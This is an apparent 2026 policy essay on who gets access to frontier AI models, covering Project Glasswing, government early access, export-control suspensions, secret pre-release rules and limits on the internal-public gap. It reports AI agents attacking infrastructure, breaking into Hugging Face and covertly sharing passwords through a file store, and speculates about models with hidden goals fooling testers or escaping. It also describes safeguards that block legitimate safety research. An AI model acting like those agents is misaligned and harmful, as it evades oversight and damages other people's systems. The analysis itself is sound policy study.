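Defenders used the model heavily. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

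Fixing other people's software went much more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 by late May. The company's public dashboard, which counts flaws of every severity, listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

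In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In the update he was criticising, Anthropic had already given reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and several had asked for fewer reports because they were overloaded. Anthropic withheld details because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

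That explanation is plausible, but outsiders had no way to check it. On Schneier's other point, the strongest evidence of Mythos's capabilities is about carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If so, the partners' main advantage was in turning flaws into working attacks, which makes it more important to choose partners carefully.

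Because patching is slow, sharing with defenders also creates a secret to guard. Until someone fixes a flaw, every organisation that knows about it could use it in an attack. The number of known flaws has kept growing. In October, *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) repeated an Anthropic figure of 129,000 verified findings by Glasswing partners and pointed out that verified flaws are not necessarily fixed. A mandate that gave hacking capabilities to hundreds of organisations without paying for repairs could leave potential attackers better informed and software little safer.

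### Who chose the recipients

A commentator in UN Today calls the decision to hold Mythos back remarkable but objects that a private company then decided who got it, without a government mandate or international oversight. Defenders without access may also lose business to those who have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in an industry that used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure.

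Anthropic's criterion was sensible, and nothing suggests it chose badly. But rejected organisations had no independent body to appeal to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 additions, so outsiders couldn't see whether it had applied the criterion evenly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and all three also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for such work. A law could create one, though a government that controlled who received access could leave out its opponents.

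The companies have since moved from picking partners towards taking applications. Anthropic's public models block most security work, but in October 2026 the company opened three levels of less restricted access to security professionals who pass its checks. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Vetted defenders in the programme could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for stronger hacking skills and fewer refusals, and later GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was mainly more permissive. Open applications are fairer than a private list, but each company still writes the rules and judges the applicants.

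By default, Anthropic also requires users of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. This is a reasonable requirement for a bank's security team, and it probably lowers p considerably. But an opposition party or an auditor investigating Anthropic might not want the company to see its questions, so a sharing mandate meant to restrain developers would need someone else to do the monitoring.

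### The case for fewer users

People who worry mainly about theft draw a different lesson from the same events. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the strongest internal models need tighter protection than models sold to the public, because they include versions without safeguards, versions deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the company's training systems. The essay rates the leading companies' security at roughly the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is enough to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders but not a hostile state. It recommends at least the fourth level for the riskiest internal models.

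Several leaks support this concern. Shortly before the Mythos breach, Anthropic exposed information about the model through a misconfigured website system and mistakenly published the source code of its programming tool. AI Frontiers adds that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. It also explains that a hostile state would gain more by stealing a model fresh from training, because that would draw it level with the leader, whereas waiting for public release before stealing the weights would keep it months behind.

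This argument is strongest against sharing weights or research, since every extra copy needs the same expensive protection. It is weaker against hosted access, which leaves the weights where they are, although the contractor's case shows that accounts also need guarding. Forethought also asks for strong security, including against a company's own senior executives, who could use an unguarded model themselves. The two positions are compatible if the weights stay in one heavily protected place and several outside bodies use the model there under supervision.

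Auditors may need access to models without safeguards, which are the ones the essay argues most strongly for locking away. They could work inside the developer's secured offices, which would limit the risk of theft, but they would then need the company's cooperation to get in.

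## Access for governments at home and abroad

An auditor can use a model inside a developer's offices only if the developer allows it, whereas a government can penalize the developer for refusing. Governments also have their own hackers and networks, so they can do more with a model than most auditors can.

### What a government gains

Governments usually ask for early access so that they can test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same. Government testers can check for some things a company can't, such as whether a model can work out a classified weapons design, because they already know the design.

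Early access also helps an agency defend its own networks, because it can look for flaws before attackers have an equally strong model. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws far faster than anyone patched them, which suggests that an agency won't fix much in a few weeks, but it will learn what to fix first.

The access also lets officials check on the company. California's officials read the developer's own summaries. Officials who have used the model for a month can tell whether such a summary is true, at least on the subjects they tested. If they tested only hacking, they will know little about whether the model is automating AI research.

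### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A company can work out whether a training run passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The NSA's method has the advantage of measuring what a model can do. Tech Policy Press points out that a developer can get around a compute threshold by keeping its training under it, or by adding abilities afterwards with retraining that takes little compute.

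The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under the framework, a developer could give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before public release. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of government access.

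For up to a month, the developer and the executive branch could be the only users of the model. Kokotajlo worried that these two would collude, and under the framework they also choose who gets the model next.

The framework is poorly suited to the models that matter most for exclusive control. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they don't apply to a model that a company intends to keep for its own researchers. The company could still ask the government for a ruling on a model under development, but it has little reason to under the order.

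One clause of the order could widen access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. On June 12 it told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had launched both models days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House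 forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all of them.

Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Applying them to the mere use of a model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Outsiders could not easily judge the government's reasons because it did not publish its letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary because the government had not relied on a formal test or agreed threshold.

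On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

The ban was aimed at misuse, but for the 18 days it lasted, it moved two of the world's strongest models closer to exclusive control. Customers lost access, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have been among the first to notice an abuse. Nothing in the ban's reported terms stopped the company's American staff from using the models.

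### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans before launching GPT-5.6. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

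Accounts differ on how much the government was involved in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the recipients as entities that the federal government had vetted.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight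 from Congress or the public.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government then refused that too, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In an October 30 letter, it withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), citing grounds including national security, commercial confidentiality and presidential privilege. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds as of November 6.

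The government did have to describe each record, and its descriptions show that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's announcement and five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were clearing recipients before the rules were final. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them.

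### Why critics call it licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, has the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. Adam Conner had set out his reasoning in a piece for the Center for American Progress, where he works. He argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Every developer could see from the June 12 order what might happen to a company that displeased the government, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited launch it didn't want.

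Conner's think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also described the executive order as setting up involuntary preapproval.

The system's informality makes it harder to challenge. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit scheme would need statutory backing and that courts would quickly stop one without it. A licensing law would also normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal to a judge. A company that agrees to an informal request gets none of these and has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

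The label fits June and July well. It is less certain for the months since, because outsiders can't see the framework's terms for developers, and much stronger models have gone on public sale. Both restrictions also ended within three weeks. A short delay before release may be reasonable to allow a security test, and it disrupts customers less than withdrawing a model they already use.

Who had the models in the meantime matters more for exclusive control than the label does. The framework gives the executive early access to a model, and the restrictions made most others wait. Both apply at release, when outsiders would otherwise gain access, and neither requires a developer to stop using the model internally. Delaying public release by a month therefore adds a month to the gap between internal and public access, while the executive and its approved partners avoid the extra wait.

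### Including legislatures, courts and opposition parties

Conner writes that executive-only access could, for example, let the administration secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening, but with the partner list secret, the Democrats might never find out. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of politics, warned that any regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power.

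His remedies are mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override of decisions to restrict a model. These would help a good deal with abuse of the power to block, but none gives Congress a model to use, which matters on some questions. When the Commerce Department cited national security on June 12, a congressional committee with its own access could have had an engineer try the jailbreak and see how much harm it allowed. Without access, the committee would have had to take either the government's word or Anthropic's.

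Congress already has bipartisan committees that handle classified intelligence. Giving their technical staff supervised hosted access would add few users. The minority party's staff would need to be able to run tests without the majority's permission, since a majority from the president's party might never ask awkward questions. Someone outside the executive branch would also need to hold their logs.

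Courts need less access because a judge acts only when somebody brings a case, so a standing account would mostly go unused. An independent expert with temporary access could tell the judge whether a model does what the government alleges.

Wider access increases security risk, but only modestly if it is limited to a few vetted staff working in a secure room. The order already contemplates giving covered models to local utilities and rural hospitals, and an administration willing to trust those users with a model would struggle to argue that giving it to a congressional intelligence committee is too risky. This argument is weaker for models without safeguards, which only a handful of people in any branch should be able to use.

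### What allies could rely on

The June 12 order treated British and Japanese officials the same as Chinese ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos and lost it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the spring with an American company's agreement, which a US government order can override. An ally with hosted access can therefore lose it if the developer decides to close the account or the US government orders it to.

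The framework's secrecy makes planning harder. Conner's Lawfare article lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy treats the American measures as a problem of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use advanced AI without another country's permission.

An ally could instead download a Chinese model, which American officials could not withdraw once the weights were on the ally's computers. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. But the best downloadable models are some months behind the frontier, and an intelligence agency would have to worry about who trained them.

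### Building a model together

Governments could also share a frontier model by building one jointly. They would own it from the start, so they would not need to order an existing company to share its model. A blueprint from Oxford proposes joint development by middle powers, countries with substantial economies and research but without an AI industry like that of the United States or China. Another proposal, which would distribute power very differently, would have the United States lead a project with its allies.

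| Arrangement | Who would hold the weights | Who could cut the others off | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to an American model | The American developer | The developer or the US government | None |
| Middle-power project | The members, in one host country or several | The host country, unless the members split control; chip suppliers could slow later models | One more, if the project reaches the frontier |
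| US-led allied project | Probably a facility in the United States | The US government, unless allies hold copies or part of the key | Down to one in the US if it absorbs the companies; otherwise unchanged or one more |

Members can reduce their dependence on the host by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* members can unlock the model together, but fewer than *k* cannot. Suppose five members take part and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the model. If one country holds the whole key, the chance of misuse is 10%. If any three of the five can unlock the model, it falls to:

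10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The same rule protects members from being cut off, because three would have to refuse before the other two lost the model. Requiring all five to agree would reduce the chance of misuse further, to 0.001%, but it would let any member block access for everyone. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the project would lose its model 41% of the time.

Real governments don't decide independently, and allies under the same threat may all want to do the same dangerous thing. The scheme also protects stored weights better than weights in use. Computers must decrypt the model to run it, and the country hosting them could seize them. Running full copies in several countries would solve this, but it would also give thieves more places to try.

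A US-led project has the better chance of staying at the frontier, because it could start with American companies' staff, chips and methods. Allied officials working inside it would be witnesses whom a president can't dismiss. But if the project replaced Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three companies that might check one another would become one organisation. Whoever gained control of it, perhaps by expelling the allies in a crisis, would have no American rival. Allies would want a treaty that protected their nationals from a repeat of June 12, and copies of the model weights in their own countries in case Washington broke the treaty. An allied project that left the companies independent would avoid most of this danger, but it would have to compete with them for researchers and chips.

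The middle-power project is less likely to create a monopoly, but its models are more likely to fall too far behind to matter. A frontier training run costs about $1 billion, so ten countries could afford to pay $100 million each, but they would also need researchers, data centres and money for every later model. Catching up to existing models costs less than developing the best one, so the countries might be able to build a model six months behind the frontier. That would be enough to keep hospitals and ministries running through another American suspension of access, but it would be a much weaker check on a developer whose AI had doubled the pace of its research.

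## Limits on the gap between internal and public models

A government that builds its own model gains another supplier, but existing developers can still develop more capable models in private. A law could instead limit the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can use. The developer would keep its model weights and methods but would have to sell outsiders access to a model nearly as capable as the one its own staff use.

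### Months, points or computing power

A delay limit would restrict how long a developer's staff may use a model before any paying customer can. A capability limit would cap the difference in score between the developer's best internal model and the best public one. A compute minimum would require a developer to use a set share of its computing power to serve outside customers, leaving less for its own research.

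When AI improves at a steady pace, a delay in months converts easily into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the usual 14 points a year, a 9-month delay equals 10.5 points, but if progress doubles to 28 points a year, it equals 21. That is about the difference between Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A fixed limit of 7 points would let a developer stay 6 months ahead at 14 points a year, but only 3 months ahead at 28.

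The pace of improvement has already changed once. Epoch AI dates the trend of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace a 7-point limit would allow a gap of 14 months.

A capability limit addresses the worry about exclusive control better than a delay limit does. When research speeds up, a capability limit shortens the time a company can stay ahead, while a delay limit lets its capability lead grow. But a delay limit requires little more than a dated record of who used which model, while a capability limit requires a score that both the company and the government accept. Fable 5's score of 162.5 had a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is almost as wide as the 7-point limit. A company accused of being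 8 points ahead could reasonably argue that it was 5 points ahead, within the limit.

Actual gaps also don't match the trend line. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones on average, but 8 points behind in score, while the trend line rises by less than 5 points in four months.

A compute minimum doesn't limit the gap on either of the other measures. A developer could devote 70% of its chips to customers and serve them only last year's model. It would probably offer a better one, because better models earn more, but the rule wouldn't require it.

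### Five sources of a gap

Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists, from most to least serious, five things that can leave outsiders with worse AI than a developer's staff have. Nardo is mainly concerned with independent safety researchers and auditors, but most of the list applies to any customer.

| Source of the gap | What happens | Which limit would help |
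|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The developer never sells its best model, or sells it only to a few partners | Delay limit or capability limit |
| Delay | Staff get the model months before customers | Delay limit or capability limit |
| Safeguards | The public version refuses work that the internal version will do | Capability limit, if testers leave the safeguards on |
| Cost and rate limits | Outsiders can't run the model as much as staff can | Compute minimum, in part, because more chips serve customers |
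| Elicitation | Staff retrain the model for their own tasks and outsiders can't | None |

In late June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models, Nardo estimated perhaps a 10% chance that the current generation would be the last sold widely. Much stronger models have gone on sale since. Nardo's other forecast is still untested. It was that developers would probably not widely sell AI that outperforms human AI researchers until they had reached superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

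Safeguards may matter more than Nardo expected. Nardo had heard no safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several did in the comments. One found Fable 5 unusable for anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even with toy models. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, was blocked fairly often while reviewing documents. A third commenter, however, had worked all day on unusual model designs without a refusal.

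On cost, Nardo expects outside groups to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI if developers charge them no markup. That may hold for large philanthropies, but few legislatures or newspapers have such budgets. Nardo expects elicitation to matter least, since a model tuned for a developer's own work should also do well on similar work elsewhere. A commenter replied that retraining matters much more to people studying a model than to those who only want it to do a job.

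The post also estimates the loss from a delay, using figures from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Each figure is how many times faster AI software research would go with a given AI model's help.

| Forecast date | Best internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, when AI fully automates coding | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
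| February 2029, when AI beats top experts at virtually all mental work | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, staff would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders whose model was three months older. By May 2029, a three-month gap would make them 20 times as fast, and a six-month gap almost 190 times as fast.

The gap widens because of the assumption that each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. If the speed-up instead doubled at regular intervals, a 3-month delay would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor. Nardo marked the two smallest figures as guesses and expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will do a lot of work that AI speeds up less than it does software development. The dates are also uncertain. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of coding.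 The later rows are best read as an illustration of how a harmless delay could become dangerous.

### When did the public get Mythos?

The effect of such a limit depends heavily on what the law counts as release, as Anthropic's Mythos models show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff began using an early version widely on February 24, 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage its internal systems. Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 105 days after the wide internal use began.

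Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes a new model, somewhat stronger than the one staff had received in February. It comes in two configurations, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable's safeguards screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation or to build rival frontier models. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

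At least four dates are defensible as the end of the gap:

| Event in 2026 | Days after February 24 | What the law would have to count as release |
|---|---|---|
| April 7: chosen partners get Mythos Preview | 42 | Access for selected organisations |
| April 23: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 58 | A rival's public model with a similar score |
| June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 105 | The same developer's newer model, with safeguards |
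| None by late June | More than 120 | Mythos itself, on general sale |

California's statute treats giving a model to partners as deployment, so the April 7 date would count under it. The AI Futures Project took the strictest view and, in late June, still described Mythos as unreleased after four months. Fable 5 was withdrawn for 18 days under the American export order, three days after its launch, so a law would also have to specify whether a withdrawn model still counts as released.

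For most work, the delay can fairly be said to have ended on June 9, when customers got Fable 5, a model at least as good as the one staff had been using since February. But for hacking, biology and frontier AI research, customers mostly got Opus 4.8. A delay limit that counted Fable 5 as a full release would therefore have missed the gap in AI research, which matters most for exclusive control.

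A 7-point capability limit probably wouldn't have applied to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview. The two indexes are not directly comparable, but if that difference carries over to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview would score about 160 there. On February 24, the best public model scored 156.2 and Anthropic's best public model scored 155.0. The gap would therefore have been around 4 or 5 points, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. A jump in a single dangerous skill can have little effect on an index that merges many benchmarks, so a capability limit would need separate scores for hacking and AI research.

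How much Anthropic gained from those 105 days is unclear. Despite its staff's fourfold gain in productivity, the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, partly because experiments still need scarce computing power. If that estimate is right, using Mythos for 105 days gave Anthropic less than 105 days of extra progress.

### Proposals from the AI Futures Project

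AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (summer 2026) turns these ideas into draft rules. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project mainly aims to slow AI down to give people more time to make it safe. It calls the proposals tentative and says it developed them in less than a week.

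One proposal, an outside-inference minimum, would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to run models for external customers. Another 25% would go to safety research that the company must publish. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5,000 chips. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because no chips would be left to train new models.

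A company could evade this rule by getting customers to do its research. It might sell computing time to a friendly firm, which would use the model to generate training data and send the data back. The proposal would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outsiders and from training on customers' data.

A different rule would let companies use a model to do or assist with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training on January 1 could go on sale in April but couldn't help the company's researchers until October. The public would have it six months before the researchers did, making the gap negative.

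The AI Futures Project mentions the negative gap as a likely side benefit, but the rule does not guarantee it. The company would not have to start selling the model in April, although waiting would lose it revenue. It could also use the new model immediately for anything other than AI research, including hacking or advice on how to win political influence. The rule slows the growth of a lead, but an executive could still have sole use of a model that is better at strategy or hacking than anyone else in the world.

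The nine-month lag would have the most effect when AI is improving fastest. The company's research models would be 10.5 points behind its newest model at the usual pace and 21 points behind at double that pace. The AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt that AI progress will accelerate, since the rule would burden them little if they are right.

A third rule would have companies publicly release any model nearly or fully able to automate AI research before using it internally for that research. AI Futures Project thinks this is the best policy for such models, but says so only in a footnote to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post whose author describes it as unpolished. This is the only one of the three rules that requires public release.

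### The case against delaying public deployment

The post describes a case in which a developer uses a model to automate AI research and the model builds its own successor. If the model has hidden goals, or secretly serves one executive, it can pass those goals or that loyalty on to the successor. A safety test just before the successor goes on sale may come too late, because by then the successor may be able to fool the testers. It might also escape before the test, or a rival or thief might release it.

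Delaying only the public release therefore does not address the most dangerous step. It also means that fewer people can study the model or build defences with it, and that society sees less of how fast AI is moving. The author recommends against delaying public deployment unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Measures such as the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act might do harm in this way, although the author is far from confident that they do.

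This argument is stronger the more of the research the AI does without people. If humans still choose the experiments and read the results, as Google reported of its own work, a test before public release can catch many problems. The argument shows only that internal use deserves at least as much caution as release, not that release is safe.

### Whether the market already limits the gap

Even without a law, developers have a strong reason to release good models quickly. Dean W. Ball argued in June 2026 that a frontier model has only a short time to earn back its cost before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scores on Epoch AI's index support his argument. According to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but no later model had led for much more than three months. A company that held a model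 back for nine months would probably find better ones already on sale.

This incentive works only while a model is worth more to its developer as a product than as a tool for the developer's own research. AI Frontiers expects the advantage of keeping a model internal to grow as AI approaches human level at technical work. A limit adopted now would therefore burden developers little until they stopped wanting to sell. It would also be easier to pass now than later, over the opposition of a company already far ahead.

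### Rushed releases and misuse

A deadline could push a developer to release a model before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, which would have exceeded a three-month limit. Even without a legal deadline, Anthropic used broad filters that blocked some harmless work so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. A less careful company under a deadline might instead release a model with weak filters.

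A delay limit doesn't have to force anyone to release a dangerous model. The developer could stop its own staff from using the model until the safeguards were ready, and nobody would then have exclusive control of it. If the delay were counted from first internal use, companies would also have a reason to do more testing before that date. In February, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour review, its first such check before wide internal use.

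Misuse soon after release is a more serious problem, because delay can help defenders. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start of at least two months. A law requiring public release in February would have given attackers and defenders the tool at the same time.

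The danger in biology may be greater. Anthropic gave six two-person teams 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease with Mythos 5's help. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams of plant disease specialists, so the model seemed to make up for missing expertise. The test was small, but Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

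The AI Futures Project accepts that delaying public release reduces misuse in the short term. It considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that, because a society that has used each generation of AI will be better prepared for the next. It considers the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low. Its long-term argument is plausible but speculative, while the benefit of giving defenders a few months' head start is already visible. A sensible limit would allow a longer delay for hacking and biology than for other abilities, much as Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos does.

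### Slowing down and relabelling

A developer 10 points ahead under a 7-point limit could comply by releasing a better public model, no longer using its best internal one, or training its next model more slowly. People who want only to prevent exclusive control should be satisfied with any of these, since each narrows the gap. But a slowdown would hurt patients waiting for a drug that the better model might help discover. The AI Futures Project would welcome the slowdown, but it estimates that Chinese developers would need only about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

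Relabelling ordinary work as testing is harder to justify. A company could do it because a law would probably have to exempt testing, since nobody should release an untested model. Testing and ordinary work also overlap. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively in their daily work and found that it fell short. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them too easily. A cap on the number of testers, or on the computing power they use, would leave less room for abuse than judging each employee's intent.

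A company could also manipulate a model's age. Developers train models continuously and save many versions. Under a delay limit, a company would want to call each version a new model so that the delay period kept restarting. Under the 9-month rule, it might instead describe a heavily retrained model as an old one with minor updates. Either law would need to define how much retraining makes a new model, and auditors would have to check the company's account against its training records.

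### Help to rivals

The AI Futures Project thinks faster AI development may be the biggest drawback of public release. Other companies can distill a new model or use it to automate their own research, and both bring powerful AI closer and shrink the leader's advantage. The group currently guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, partly because developers may be able to block the use of their models for frontier AI research.

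Fable 5 already has such a block. Anthropic says it is worried about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards, though at least one of Nardo's commenters suspected that the block had more to do with competition. Whatever the motive, the block slows competitors in catching up with Anthropic in AI research. A law that accepted the model with the block as a public release would let the company comply while keeping for itself the ability that most increases its lead, but a law that required release without the block would let every competitor use the model to catch up.

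## Requiring developers to share models or research with rivals

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to help competitors catch up. Both are based on the view that developers race largely because each fears what happens if a rival automates AI research first, and that sharing would remove much of that fear. Under internal model transparency, a developer that uses a model internally would have to let researchers at rival developers use it too. Under total research transparency, developers would publish how they build their models but keep the weights secret.

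### Letting rivals use the model

Internal model transparency requires a developer to give competitors hosted access to a model once its own staff begin using it. Rivals could therefore use the model months before the public does.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for training a model to do science. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to build the better science model, despite its worse data. If Anthropic had to share the coding model with Google DeepMind's researchers, they would have an equally good tool and better data. Building the best coding model would no longer help Anthropic win in other fields, so it would have less reason to hurry. Google DeepMind could wait for Anthropic's model and spend its own money elsewhere.

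Developers already restrict rivals' access to their models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. A sharing mandate would forbid such cutoffs, and it would also have to forbid filters like the one in Fable 5 that blocks frontier AI research.

Rivals might also find dangers that the developer missed. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked its infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agents had used a file store as a message board to share passwords and techniques. According to the proposal, safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could have uncovered problems that OpenAI did not. That seems optimistic, because the behaviour arose among many agents working side by side, and a rival sending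 ordinary requests to the model might never have seen it.

Congress could impose the rule on American developers alone, without a treaty. The proposal does not specify which companies count as rivals, what they would pay, or how anyone would detect a developer giving them a weakened version of its model.

### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan, includes total research transparency, which depends on a treaty between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look*).

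The plan separates the data centres that develop AI from those that serve customers. Companies would still own their research data centres, but several companies would keep their machines on one campus, where American and Chinese auditors would monitor them. Each campus would have two stores of information. One would hold the weights, some of the training data and some technical settings, and nobody, including the company's staff, could look inside it. The other would hold the code, the AI systems' written reasoning and nearly everything else, and anyone in the world could request material from it.

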